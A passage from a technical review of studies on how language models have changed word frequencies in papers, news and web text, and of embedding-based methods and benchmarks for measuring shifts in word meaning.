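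The results for pairs containing *nuanced* also fit the hypothesis poorly. The adjective had the largest increase between Base and Instruct, but participants chose the version with it only 46.6% of the time. They may already have associated it with chatbots, as Juzek and Ward suggest. Preference training is still the best available explanation for the overuse, but the comparison of models supports it much better than the experiment does.

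Juzek and Ward speculate that raters who skim unfamiliar text treat certain words as a sign of quality. If so, a model would learn to use *nuanced* or *underscore* where the word impresses raters, even when another word would be more exact. This could make the word's meaning less precise in model text, though the experiment measured only which abstract people preferred.

### Counts from full papers

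Abstracts are short and formulaic, and authors may be especially willing to let a model polish them. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore examined the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences. They started with 20,000 of the most common English words rather than a list of suspected marker words, and grouped inflected forms such as *delves* and *delved*, which left 14,484 words.

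For each word, they fitted a line to its yearly frequency and allowed the slope to change in 2022:

frequency = b₀ + b₁(year − 2015) + b₂ × max{0, year − 2022}

Here b₁ is the trend up to 2022 and b₂ is the change in that trend afterwards. In the reported results, 796 words surged after 2022, 71 rose and then dropped, and 199 declined. The surging words include *establish* and *underscore*, and the declining ones include *good*, *show* and *happen*. *Delve* peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025.

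How these totals compare with chance depends on the significance threshold, which Bekkerman and colleagues do not state for individual words. For their other measures they use a threshold of 1%, which corrects for testing five disciplines at once but not for testing 14,484 words. At the usual 5% threshold, about 724 words would pass by chance even if no trend had changed, roughly half upward and half downward. The 796 surges would then be only about twice the 362 expected by chance, and the 199 declines would be fewer than expected.

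The small number of declines suggests that the actual criterion was stricter. With a 1% criterion, chance would produce about 72 surges, and most of the 796 would be real. These estimates are rough because words from the same papers and years tend to rise and fall together, so the number of false positives could be well above or below the average. Each regression also has only eleven yearly points, three of them after 2022.

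Moving the breakpoint to 2018 and counting the surges again would be a simple way to settle the matter. ChatGPT could not have caused any surges at that date, so researchers could use their number to estimate how many of the 796 to discount. Bekkerman and colleagues ran such a test for the diversity of topics in each discipline, but they report none for individual words. Until someone runs one for words, the total is less well supported than the surges in the best-known words on the list, which several other studies have found independently.

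Their comparison of abstracts with the rest of the paper is more robust. In arXiv papers, 20 of the surging words made up 0.24% of abstracts in 2015 and 0.55% in 2025, while their share of the body rose from 0.11% to 0.25%. These words are about twice as common in abstracts as in the body, as they were before ChatGPT. Studies of abstracts therefore overstate how common marker words are in a typical paper, but not their proportional growth.

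Bekkerman and colleagues tested 14,484 words, and 7% of them showed a change. They call the affected vocabulary negligibly small, but this is misleading because they compare it with the tens of millions of distinct words in their corpus, not with the words they tested. Still, they found no significant change after 2022 in how varied the vocabulary was within short stretches of text. Writers, or their models, seem to have replaced some words with others without using a noticeably wider or narrower range.

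### Surplus papers and repeated words

*Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) uses a simpler method that anyone with access to a searchable database can repeat. Gray counted the papers in Dimensions, a database covering all fields, whose full text contained certain words. For the baseline, Gray assumes that a word's frequency could have kept growing for two more years by as much as it did in its fastest year of growth before 2023.

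For example, the share of papers containing *additionally* never grew by more than 9% in a year between 2016 and 2022. Two more years of 9% growth would have multiplied the 2022 share by 1.09², or about 1.19. Instead, the share grew by 20% in 2023 and 39% in 2024, which multiplied it by 1.67. It was therefore about 40% higher in 2024 than it would have been with 9% growth each year.

For the main estimate, Gray counted papers containing at least two of eight words, including *additionally*, *crucial*, *pivotal* and *noteworthy*, because a single one could easily occur by chance. About 1.58 million papers did in 2024, against a projected 849,000. The surplus of 731,000 was 12.2% of the year's papers. As a control, Gray ran the same search for *red*, *blue* and *yellow*. Papers containing at least two of these colors fell short of the projection by 0.1% of the year's papers, so better indexing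 of full text cannot explain the surplus.

The surplus depends heavily on the choice of words, however. The 12.2% surplus is the highest, and other pairs of marker words gave surpluses as low as 2.4%. Searching only titles and abstracts for the same eight words gave a surplus of 1.4%, because a short text is less likely to contain two of them. These percentages depend on the search as well as the amount of model use, so comparing them across studies is risky.

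Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, looked at how marker words cluster within papers. They tracked 12 terms in six databases and in the full text of 2.4 million biomedical papers. The share of full texts that used a form of *underscore* rose from about 3% in 2022 to nearly 30% in 2025. The share using it at least six times rose from 0.013% to 1.37%.

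Marker words also became more likely to occur together. In 2022, about 7% of papers with *delve* also had *underscore*, compared with 59% in 2024. Part of that increase came from *underscore* becoming much more common in papers overall. But the correlation between the two words' counts, which adjusts for how common each word is, also rose from 0.02 to 0.31.

If each marker word were spreading separately as a fashion, the words would have little reason to cluster in the same papers. A model that edits a whole paper would introduce several at once, though a writer who had absorbed the model's style might do the same. The clustering therefore favors model editing but doesn't rule out writers having adopted the words themselves.

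Kousha and Thelwall also compared each term with a traditional alternative in titles, abstracts and keywords. Between 2022 and 2024, *underscore* rose by 1,062% and *highlight* by 86%. In percentage points, however, *highlight* rose more, from 5.1% to 9.4% of papers (4.3 points), while *underscore* rose from 0.25% to 2.87% (2.6 points). *Enhance*, which they treat as the traditional alternative to *heighten*, nearly doubled to 18.8%. Words like *highlight* and *enhance* are poor controls because models overuse them too, and their growth probably affects more sentences than the growth of the rare words that attract attention.

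### News in 34 languages

Juzek extended the search for marker words to news writing in 34 languages, using an archive of sentences from online news. For each language, Juzek took up to 100,000 sentences from 2020 and 2021, had GPT-4.1-mini complete each one from its first half, and compared the model's completions with the original human-written second halves.

Juzek ranked words by a log prevalence ratio. Let c be the number of continuations in which a word appears within a 12-word window, and N the total number of continuations. The estimated prevalence is:

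prevalence = (c + ½) / (N + 1)

The log prevalence ratio is the natural logarithm of the model's prevalence divided by the human prevalence. A word that the model and human writers use equally often scores 0. *Emphasize* appeared in 16 human continuations and 5,180 of the model's, which gives ln(5,180.5 / 16.5), or about 5.75. Adding 0.5 to each count prevents division by zero for words such as *additionally*, which appeared 421 times in the model's text and never in the human text. Juzek ranked only words that appeared in at least 20 of the model's continuations, to exclude chance results.

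The lists had much in common across languages. Verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" were among the 200 most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, including Turkish, Finnish and Chinese.

The ratio identifies words that the model favors. To see whether these words have become more common in the news, Juzek compared the frequency of the top 20 in each language in 2020–2021 with their frequency in 2023–2024. On average, their frequency rose by 15.1%, while the frequency of baseline words, which the model and people use about equally, fell by 4.5%. The top 20 words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. In English, their frequency rose by 25.5%, far less than in scientific abstracts.

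The changes were statistically significant in every language, including those where the words declined, but with samples this large even trivial differences are significant. The consistency across languages is better evidence. If rises and falls were equally likely, 26 or more rises out of 34 would occur about 0.15% of the time. However, the languages are not fully independent, because world events affect news in all of them.

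The change also varies widely between languages, from a rise of 89% in Romanian to a fall of 33% in Persian. The archive stores shuffled sentences without their sources, so researchers cannot match outlets across periods. A change in the mix of outlets could explain some of these extremes, and the baseline words correct for it only if it affects them in the same way as the listed words. The average rise is smaller, at 9.9%, when the list includes the top 50 words instead of the top 20.

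Marker words also differ between models. GPT-4.1-mini came out after the period under study, but its ranking of English words correlated at 0.92 with that of the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it is a reasonable stand-in for the version of ChatGPT that people were using. Its ranking correlated at 0.85 with that of Anthropic's Haiku but at only 0.46 with that of Google's Gemini, so a list of marker words from one company's model could miss much of the influence of another's.

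### Marker words on the web

In their Pew Research Center study, Bestvater and colleagues also counted 27 marker words and phrases, including *delve*, *tapestry* and *testament* but also everyday words such as *key* and *essential*. They counted these, along with some other habits of AI writing, only on sampled web pages published after November 2022. The table shows two of these counts alongside the share of .com pages of any age on which their detector found signs of AI authorship.

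| Period | Marker words per 10,000 words | Em dashes per 10,000 words | .com pages with signs of AI authorship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half of 2023 | 11.9 | 5.8 | 1.6% |
| Second half of 2023 | 21.4 | 4.2 | 2.8% |
| First half of 2024 | 25.7 | 5.3 | 3.8% |
| Second half of 2024 | 23.6 | 4.6 | 4.7% |
| First half of 2025 | 24.8 | 6.3 | 5.5% |
| Second half of 2025 | 28.2 | 8.6 | 6.6% |
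| First half of 2026 | 26.0 | 11.2 | 9.4% |

The frequency of marker words more than doubled, from 11.9 to 26.0 per 10,000, but two thirds of that rise had happened by the second half of 2023. From then until 2026, their frequency rose by only about a fifth, while the share of .com pages with signs of AI authorship more than tripled.

The two series are not strictly comparable. The detector's figures cover pages of any age, so they would climb as new pages accumulated even if models wrote a constant share of the new pages. The first count of marker words may also be unrepresentative, since few pages dated after November 2022 existed in early 2023. But the em dash counts come from the same recent pages as the marker word counts and followed a very different course, hardly changing until 2025 and then nearly doubling.

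The most likely reason is that the signs of model writing change as models change and as people learn to notice them. Newer models may use *tapestry* less and em dashes more, and writers may delete words that have become known as signs of model writing. A researcher who relied on the 27 words alone would conclude that the growth of model text on the web had nearly stopped in 2024. Anyone who tracks marker words over several years needs to update the list using text from current models, but also keep tracking the old words, because people might continue to use a word after models have dropped it.

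### What frequency can show about meaning

Frequency does set limits on how far a word's average meaning could have moved because of its extra uses. Suppose a word is r times as common as expected, and that the uses one would have expected anyway are still divided among its senses as before. The extra uses then make up a fraction 1 − 1/r of the total. If a sense used to account for a share s of the word's uses, its new share must lie between:

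s/r and s/r + (1 − 1/r)

At the lower limit none of the extra uses have that sense, and at the upper limit all of them do. English marker words in Juzek's news archive rose by 25.5%, so r is about 1.26, and a sense that used to make up 20% of a word's uses could now make up between 16% and 36%. For *delves* in biomedical abstracts, where r is 28, the range is less than 1% to 97%. This second range is approximate because Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts, not individual uses. Old dictionaries and corpora are therefore a fairly good guide to what a marker word means in today's news, but of almost no use for working out what *delves* now means in scientists' abstracts.

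The limits fail if the meaning of the expected uses has also changed. A word can keep the same frequency while one sense replaces another, so searching only among words whose frequency has risen sharply will miss such cases.

We also can't tell from a count where in the range the truth lies. *Establish*, one of the words whose use rose sharply in the study by Bekkerman and colleagues, can mean to set something up or to show that it is true. The verb *show* declined over the same period. If models are replacing *show* with *establish*, the "show to be true" sense should be becoming more common, perhaps in sentences where the evidence only suggests something. But the same frequencies would result if scientists were founding more research centers and describing more new protocols.

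The mix of subjects in a database also affects how often words appear. Kousha and Thelwall point out that *foster* is common in social work and *heighten* in psychology, as in "heightened anxiety". If a database adds more social work journals, *foster* will become more frequent, and a larger proportion of its uses will concern children in care. If models add phrases like "foster collaboration", *foster* will also become more frequent, but that proportion will fall.

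Counting a word together with its neighbors is a first step toward telling such cases apart. Researchers could count *establish* separately before *that* and before nouns such as *center* or *protocol* to see which combinations account for the rise. This works well when they already know which senses to look for. To study hundreds of words whose use has risen sharply, without knowing how each has changed, they need a method that compares all of a word's contexts at once.

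## Measuring changes in meaning with word vectors

A word vector, or embedding, is a list of numbers that summarizes the contexts in which a word appears. Words with similar contexts have similar vectors, so a large difference between a word's vectors from 2020 and 2024 suggests that its use has changed. A static embedding represents all of a word's occurrences in a corpus with one vector, while a contextual embedding represents a single occurrence, based on the surrounding sentence.

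### Training static embeddings

The simplest static embeddings are built by counting which words appear near each other. For each word on a fixed list of context words, the researcher records how much more often it appears near the target word than chance would predict. Each position in the vector stands for the same context word in every period, so vectors from different periods can be compared directly. However, these vectors have thousands of entries, and rare words can distort them.

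Most researchers therefore use programs such as word2vec, which learn shorter vectors. *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky, 2016) popularized a procedure that begins by dividing the texts into periods and running the program separately on each. The program gives every word a random vector of 300 numbers. It then goes through the text and adjusts each word's vector so that it predicts the four words on either side better and randomly chosen words worse. After many adjustments, *utilize* and *use* have similar vectors because they have similar neighbors.

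The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine.

### Aligning the periods

Training determines only where the vectors lie relative to one another, so the whole set can end up at any angle. *Statistically Significant Detection of Linguistic Change* (2014) points out that two runs on the same text can give words the same neighbors but different coordinates.

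Suppose vectors had only two entries, and a first run put *utilize* at (1, 0) and *use* at (0.8, 0.6). A second run on the same text might produce the same arrangement rotated by 90 degrees, with *utilize* at (0, 1) and *use* at (−0.6, 0.8). The cosine similarity between the two words is 0.8 in both runs. But the similarity between the two vectors for *utilize* is 0, when it should be 1. A researcher who compared the raw vectors would wrongly conclude that *utilize* had changed completely.

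Hamilton and colleagues solve this by rotating one period's vectors to match the other's as closely as possible. Mathematicians call this the orthogonal Procrustes problem:

R = argmin ‖QW₁ − W₂‖_F, subject to QᵀQ = I

W₁ and W₂ contain the vectors from the two periods, with one column per word, and ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The condition QᵀQ = I restricts Q to rotations and reflections, which preserve all similarities within a period. If the singular value decomposition of W₂W₁ᵀ is UΣVᵀ, then an exact solution is R = UVᵀ. In the example, R is a quarter turn that takes (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6) to (−0.6, 0.8). After this rotation, both words have a cosine distance of 0 between runs.

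The weakness of this approach is that it matches every word to itself as closely as possible, including words that have changed. Suppose *utilize* has turned 30 degrees away from *use*, which has not moved. If these were the only two words, the best rotation would be 15 degrees, and each word would seem to have moved by that amount. With 99 stable words and one changed word, the error is only about 0.3 degrees, so the method works well when few words change. But if a fifth of the vocabulary turned by 30 degrees in the same direction, alignment would hide about 6 degrees of the change and wrongly attribute 6 degrees to every stable word. Real vectors have hundreds of dimensions and seldom turn together like this. Still, language models affect many words at once, so the error may not be negligible.

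One remedy is to align the periods using only anchor words, whose meanings are unlikely to have changed. *Fake it Till You Make it* (2021) proposes a way to select them and uses *bit*, which gained the sense "binary digit", to illustrate the problem. *Dynamics of Meaning* (2026) uses 210 anchor words to align texts from different centuries in Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka. In a study of text since 2022, good anchors would be words that people and models use about equally often, like the baseline words in Juzek's study of news.

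### Using a shared reference model

Another option is to train the word vectors for all periods in one coordinate system. In *Training Temporal Word Embeddings with a Compass*, Di Carlo, Bianchi and Palmonari (2019) compare training each period's vectors separately to asking two cartographers to map Italy without a compass. The two maps would have the same shape, but one would be rotated relative to the other.

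Their method uses the two vectors that word2vec learns for each word, one for the word as target and one for the word as context. They first train both sets on the whole corpus, ignoring dates. Then they freeze the target vectors, which serve as the compass, and train new context vectors on each period separately. These context vectors represent the words' meanings in each period, and they are comparable across periods because they are all fitted to the same frozen vectors.

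The method matched or outperformed the alternatives, even on a news corpus with only 50 million words over 27 years. One of the main tests used analogies, such as finding the word that played the same role in 1987 as *clinton* did in 1997 (*reagan*). This is a good test of whether word vectors from different periods are aligned, but it provides little evidence about whether the method can detect a subtle change in a verb's meaning.

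*Compass-aligned Distributional Embeddings for Studying Semantic Differences across Corpora* (2020) extended the approach to corpora that differ in something other than date, and *Metaphors' journeys across time and genre* (2026) used it to compare literary and nonliterary texts from the nineteenth and twenty-first centuries. Researchers could use it to study the influence of language models by training vectors for human text from before 2022, recent text and text they generate with a model, then checking whether recent usage has moved toward the model's. The three corpora should be similar in size, because the largest would otherwise influence the compass most.

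### Measures based on static vectors

After alignment, the simplest measure of change is the cosine distance between a word's vectors from two periods. Dukić and colleagues halved this distance and summed it over the four transitions between their five periods of Croatian news. The totals were 0.53 for the word for "variant", 0.51 for "intelligence" and 0.32 for "fund". The neighbors of "intelligence" changed from words like "quotient" to words like "algorithm".

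Hamilton and colleagues used cosine distance to find the ten words that had changed most in English fiction between the 1900s and the 1990s. They judged seven of the ten words found with word2vec to be genuine changes. Others, such as *romance*, were on the list because some scanned books had advertisements on their covers.

Researchers with a specific hypothesis can instead track the similarity between two words, which requires no alignment. If *utilize* is losing the sense "use to the fullest potential", its vector should become more similar to that of *use* and less similar to that of *maximize*. When Hamilton and colleagues tested word2vec on known historical shifts, it detected the correct direction in every case with the full English collection of Google Books. With a corpus about 2,000 times smaller, it was correct 87.5% of the time, and only half of the shifts were statistically significant.

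Measuring neighbor overlap also avoids alignment. *Simple, Interpretable and Stable Method for Detecting Words with Usage Change* (Gonen, Jawahar and colleagues, 2021) lists the 1,000 words most similar to the target word in each corpus and counts how many appear on both lists. A low count suggests that the word is used differently in the two corpora. The lists also help explain the difference. For example, the neighbors of *dam* included *river* and *reservoir* in tweets by older celebrities, but *damm* and *huh* in tweets by younger ones, who used *dam* as a spelling of *damn*.

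Gonen and colleagues trained each set of vectors twice and compared the resulting lists of most-changed words. Neighbor overlap gave more consistent lists than alignment in every comparison, and names did not dominate the top of its lists. It was less accurate on a German test of change over time, where its ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgments, compared with 0.81 for alignment. It was slightly more accurate on a test of differences between general and specialized German, with a correlation of 0.86 compared with 0.80. Each test had only about 20 words, so neither result is conclusive.

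Neighborhood density is the average cosine similarity between a word and its nearest neighbors, such as the 50 closest. A change in density can suggest how the word's meaning has changed. A word that specializes may move into a tight group of near-synonyms, which raises its density, while a word that generalizes may move to a sparser area. But density can also change because one period has more text or the program trained for longer. Researchers should therefore compare a word's change in density with the average change for words of similar frequency.

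### Contextual embeddings

A static vector blends all of a word's senses. Contextual models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, process whole sentences and produce a vector for each word in context. *Utilize* therefore has one vector in "utilize its full potential" and another in "we utilize a standard test". The same model produces the vectors for both periods, so they don't need to be aligned.

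*Contextualized language models for semantic change detection* (2022) describes two ways to turn these vectors into a measure of change. Average pairwise distance compares every occurrence from one period with every occurrence from the other:

APD = (1 / n₁n₂) Σᵢ Σⱼ d(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Here xᵢ and yⱼ are the vectors from the two periods, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of occurrences, and d is usually cosine distance. The alternative is to average the vectors within each period and measure the distance between the averages.

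The two measures can disagree. Suppose all uses of a word in sense A have the vector (1, 0), all uses in sense B have the vector (0, 1), and both periods are split evenly between the senses. Both periods have the same average vector, so the distance between the averages is correctly 0. But half of the pairs compare sense A with sense B, so the average pairwise distance is 0.5 even though nothing has changed. Subtracting the average distance between uses within the same period corrects for this.

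Period averages have the opposite problem, because they can hide a change in how a word is used. Suppose every early use lies halfway between the two senses, at about (0.71, 0.71), and later uses split evenly between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The averages still point in the same direction, so the distance between them is 0, while the average pairwise distance is 0.29.

A third approach is to sort the occurrences into clusters of similar vectors, treat each cluster as a sense and compare how common the senses are in each period. The usual measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the shares of each sense in the two periods, M is their average and H is entropy, then:

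JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

H(P) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 bit when the periods have no senses in common. If a word's two senses move from 60% and 40% of its uses to 45% and 55%, M is 52.5% and 47.5%, and the entropies of P, Q and M are about 0.971, 0.993 and 0.998 bits. The divergence is 0.998 − (0.971 + 0.993)/2, or about 0.016 bits.

A sense can thus go from a majority of uses to a minority with only a small divergence on this scale. Miletić and Falk's figures for *utilize* imply a shift of about the same size. If their two groups covered all the examples and each period had the same number of examples, the fuller sense fell from 45% to 30% of uses, a divergence of about 0.017 bits.

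Clustering also requires choices that affect the result. Zichert and Simons list the clustering method, the number of senses, the cluster labels and the model layers that supply the vectors. A cluster may reflect a topic or a sentence pattern rather than a sense, so researchers need to read examples from each cluster.

### The SemEval-2020 benchmark

Until 2020, researchers mostly tested these methods on their own examples. *SemEval-2020 Task 1* (Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues, 2020) provided the first shared test, and 33 teams entered 186 systems. The test covered English, German, Latin and Swedish. The English part had 37 target words and compared texts from 1810–1860 with texts from 1960–2010.

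For each English, German and Swedish word, the organizers sampled up to 100 uses from each period. Annotators compared pairs of uses and rated how closely related the meanings were on a scale from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (identical). A program then used these ratings to group the uses into senses. The work took about 100,000 judgments and 1,000 hours.

The first task was to decide whether each word had gained or lost a sense. In the three modern languages, a sense counted as gained if it appeared at most twice in the earlier sample and at least five times in the later one. The second task was to rank words by how much their mix of senses had changed, which the organizers measured with the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The two tasks could give different results for the same word. The two main senses of the German word *Eintagsfliege* ("mayfly", or something short-lived) existed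 in both periods, so the word counted as unchanged in the first task, but the shares of those senses shifted so much that it scored 0.66 in the second.

The invented shift from 60/40 to 45/55 would also count as no change in the first task, and it would score 0.13 in the second, about half the English average of 0.24. Most of the changes in the benchmark were therefore probably larger than those researchers are looking for in text written since 2022.

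The best system in the first task was right for 68.7% of words on average, compared with 57.6% for always answering "no change". In the second, the best average correlation with the human ranking was 0.527. Static embeddings beat contextual ones overall, which surprised the organizers. They suggested that researchers had not yet learned how best to use contextual models, and that the test data put these models at a disadvantage because the sentences were shuffled and the words reduced to dictionary forms. They also found that many systems' scores depended on word frequency, which matters when checking any measured shift.

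### Which methods lead now

Contextual methods have since overtaken static ones. *Contextualized language models for semantic change detection* found that contextual methods consistently outperformed aligned static vectors if researchers chose the right measure. According to *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (2026), average pairwise distance usually ranks highest.

The strongest results come from combining it with XL-LEXEME, a model further trained on pairs of sentences to recognize whether a word has the same meaning in both. On the SemEval ranking task, this combination scored 0.757 for English, 0.877 for German and 0.754 for Swedish. The average was 0.80, compared with 0.56 in the same languages for the best overall system from 2020. The combination failed on Latin, scoring −0.056. *The BD-LSC Dataset* (2026), a newer benchmark that includes slang, describes XL-LEXEME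 as competitive on some tasks.

The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of model. *A Systematic Comparison of Contextualized Word Embeddings for Lexical Semantic Change* (2024) evaluated XL-LEXEME on a range of test sets. The model's scores ran from 0.23 to 0.89 with average pairwise distance, and from 0.03 to 0.50 with clustering and the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The clustering measure performed much worse, even though it comes closest to the definition of semantic change, a change in how a word's uses divide among its senses.

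Part of the advantage of average pairwise distance may be an artifact. This distance tends to be higher for words with more senses, and in SemEval those words had higher change scores (a correlation of 0.72 for English). A measure that mostly reflected the number of senses would therefore still do fairly well.

Researchers can also ask a chatbot whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. Zichert and Simons report that this is promising but that models like BERT still do better, especially at fine distinctions over short periods.

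### The 2026 critique of the benchmark

Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, argue that SemEval-2020 is a useful but partial test. Their most basic objection is that it treats meaning as a set of separate senses, while real change is often gradual and may first appear in a word's grammatical patterns or the words usually found near it. A marker word such as *crucial* could therefore lose force without gaining or losing any sense that annotators would recognize.

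Phan-Tat and colleagues also found errors in the data. The English texts contain broken sentences and scanning errors, and the organizers' software mislabeled some target words. For example, it counted "without landing" as a use of the noun *land*. In the first 100 lines of the older Swedish texts, they counted 212 words with scanning errors. They also dispute some of the official answers, such as the one that lists the German noun *Seminar* as unchanged. They see strong evidence that its meaning shifted from a university department to a course.

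The small number of words makes the scores imprecise. With 37 English words, the margin of error for accuracy is up to 16 percentage points either way, and a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.21 to 0.71. By the same method, the interval is about 0.57 to 0.87 for XL-LEXEME's English score and 0.13 to 0.67 for the best English entry from 2020, which scored 0.436. These two intervals overlap slightly, but XL-LEXEME also leads by wide margins in German and Swedish, so the progress is probably real. Differences of a few hundredths between systems mean very little.

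### Methods that show what changed

A researcher cannot tell from a distance of 0.3 whether *utilize* has loosened, narrowed or merely appeared in articles on a new subject. Some recent methods give up accuracy to show how a word's meaning has changed. The table shows how well their rankings of the 37 English SemEval words match the human ranking.

| Method | What a researcher can see | Correlation |
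| --- | --- | --- |
| XL-LEXEME with average pairwise distance | Only the amount of change | 0.757 |
| Vectors of generated definitions | Only the amount of change | 0.637 |
| Generated definitions as senses | Which definitions became more or less common | 0.565 |
| Semantic frames | Which kinds of situation the word appears in | 0.306 |
| Grammatical relations | Which words modify it, govern it or depend on it | 0.277 |

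*Transparent Semantic Change Detection with Dependency-Based Profiles* (Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues, 2026) uses grammatical relations to detect changes in meaning. A parser identifies the words that fill each grammatical role around the target word, such as the adjectives that modify a noun. For each role, the researchers calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two periods, then average the values above 0.5. Adjectives such as *military* and *Korean* became more common with *plane*, while *horizontal* and *vertical* became rarer, as the aircraft sense grew at the expense of the geometric one.

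The same team used semantic frames in *ReFRAME or Remain* (2026). A frame is a type of situation with set roles, such as a sale, which has a buyer, a seller and goods. A parser labels the frames in each sentence, and the researchers compare how often the target word appears in each frame. *Plane* appeared more often in frames for selling and departing and less often in one for parts and wholes. The team tested only English because they found no parsers of similar quality for the other three languages.

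*Definition generation for lexical semantic change detection* (Fedorova, Kutuzov and Scherrer, 2024) used a language model to write a dictionary-style definition for each use of a word. It treated each distinct definition as a sense and compared how common the definitions were in the two periods. The model often worded the same sense in several ways, producing over 200 definitions for about 1,000 uses of *plane*, so definitions with similar spelling were merged. The score of 0.565 is the best from 18 combinations of settings, and the lowest was 0.301. Someone studying a new set of words would not know in advance which settings to use.

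Generated definitions may also hide a new or weakened use by assigning it to an established sense, because the model learned from existing dictionary entries. Grammatical relations avoid this problem because they come directly from the text. If the meaning of *utilize* has loosened, for example, its objects should include fewer words like *potential* and *capacity* and more words like *method* and *dataset*. For a handful of words a researcher has already chosen, this evidence may be more useful than a better ranking.

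### Detecting change within four years

SemEval's English texts are about 150 years apart, but at the end of 2026 only four years have passed since ChatGPT's release. According to *Leveraging Contextual Embeddings for Detecting Diachronic Semantic Shift* (2019), researchers had already begun to study changes over years or even months instead of centuries. Few studies of these shorter periods compared their results with human judgments.

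Del Tredici, Fernández and Boleda (2018), in *Short-Term Meaning Shift*, did make that comparison, using posts from an online forum for Liverpool Football Club fans: 8.5 million words from 2011–2013 and 11.9 million from 2017. They first trained vectors on a large general sample from Reddit, then updated them with the forum's earlier posts and finally with its later ones. Each stage starts from the previous stage's vectors, so this method also avoids alignment.

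Words on the forum could change meaning within weeks. In the summer of 2017, fans kept refreshing the page for news of a possible signing, and "F5", the key that refreshes a page, came to mean the anxious wait. On July 3, one person wrote "this was a happy f5" and another asked what an F5 was.

Members of the forum judged whether the meanings of 97 words had changed. Their judgments correlated with cosine distance at 0.49, with a 95% interval of about 0.32 to 0.63. The method therefore detected real short-term change, but distance accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the judgments.

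Most of the false alarms came from words that had become associated with a particular person or event. *Stubborn* had a high distance because fans in 2017 used it almost entirely about one coach, though its meaning had not changed. Del Tredici and colleagues expect this problem to be worse over short periods, when a single news story can dominate a word's contexts. Lange, Benner and colleagues (2025) report a similar case with *ttta*, a software package that includes alignment. In speeches to the German parliament, the nearest neighbors of *Ukraine* shifted from Russia and China toward Europe and then war, but the word still names the same country.

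The method also missed some metaphors. Fans wrote about shoveling coal to keep the team's train running, and *shovel* had a low distance because the words around it were the same as in literal uses.

To reduce false alarms, Del Tredici and colleagues measured how much a word's contexts varied in the later period. Words with new meanings appeared in more varied contexts than words attached to one person or event. Variability correlated with the human judgments at 0.55 and was largely independent of cosine distance, so using both measures should work better than using either alone.

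These results probably overstate how well the method would work on a full vocabulary, because the researchers had chosen about a third of the words as likely to have changed. Suppose 100 of 10,000 words have changed, and a method flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. It would flag 80 real changes and 990 false ones. Its output would be a list of candidates for people to check, which is also the purpose Gonen and colleagues give for their method.

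Gonen and colleagues also compared tweets from 2014 with tweets from 2018, in both French and Hebrew. Neighbor overlap gave more consistent results than alignment there too, but consistency does not show that the words it listed had changed in meaning.

Dividing the text into shorter periods helps to date a change but leaves less text in each. Dukić and colleagues found two-year periods too short, even with a corpus of 3.7 billion words. In *Analyzing Continuous Semantic Shifts with Diachronic Word Similarity Matrices*, Kiyama, Aida and colleagues (2025) found that yearly periods worked for common words. They compressed the counts for all years together, which puts the vectors in one coordinate system, and compared every year from 1990 to 2019 with every other. The vector for *president* moved in 1998 and 2012 but soon returned, while a shift in 2017 lasted until the data ended. Comparing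 only consecutive years would not have distinguished the brief spikes from the lasting shift. However, even the lasting shift reflected a change of president rather than a change in the word's meaning.

Existing methods can therefore detect a change in a word's dominant use within four years, as with *variant* or "F5". None of these tests shows that the methods can reliably detect a smaller shift, such as the loosening of *utilize*. Researchers could test this by replacing *use* with *utilize* in a known share of sentences from before 2022 and checking how large that share must be before a method detects the difference.

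### Choosing a method

Static embeddings are still practical for searching through thousands of words because they take little compute to train and a researcher can inspect the neighbors of any word. Neighbor overlap is a good first choice, but a shared reference model is better when there is little text from each period or when comparing more than two corpora. The search should also include words whose frequency has not changed.

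Contextual embeddings are better for testing whether a particular word has changed. The evidence favors a model trained to compare word meanings, such as XL-LEXEME, with change measured as the average pairwise distance between uses of the word from the two periods. Researchers should subtract the average distance within each period so that words with many senses don't appear to have changed. This also works for small collections such as exam scripts, because the model is already trained on other text and needs only examples of the target word.

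Clusters or generated definitions can suggest which sense of a word has become more common, but their benchmark scores are too low to rely on them alone. It is safer to fix the list of senses in advance and have people label a random sample of uses from each period without seeing the dates. For verbs like *ensure* and *utilize*, researchers should also compare the grammatical objects between periods, which can reveal a change that no dictionary lists as a separate sense.

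## Checking that a measured shift is real

A word's vectors from two periods almost never match exactly, even if its meaning has stayed the same. Some of the difference is due to chance, and some depends on how common the word is. Marker words are especially hard to check because researchers select them for a jump in frequency, which can move a vector without any change in meaning.

### Why vectors move when meaning does not

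Programs like word2vec start from random numbers, so two runs on the same text give slightly different vectors. Alignment corrects for rotation between runs but not for this variation. A model's design and parameters can also change the result. Zichert and Simons cite research on the word *racism* in which models built from the same corpus gave different results for this reason.

Small samples add more noise. A corpus contains only some of the sentences people wrote, and a different sample would give each word slightly different neighbors. Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, proved that this alone makes the expected distance greater than zero. Let x and y be vectors of length 1 for the same word, from two independent samples of the same kind of text. Then:

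‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2(x · y) = 2 × cosine distance

The average of ‖x − y‖² over many samples is twice the total variance of the vector's entries, so:

expected cosine distance = Σᵢ Var(xᵢ)

This is zero only if the vector never varies from sample to sample.

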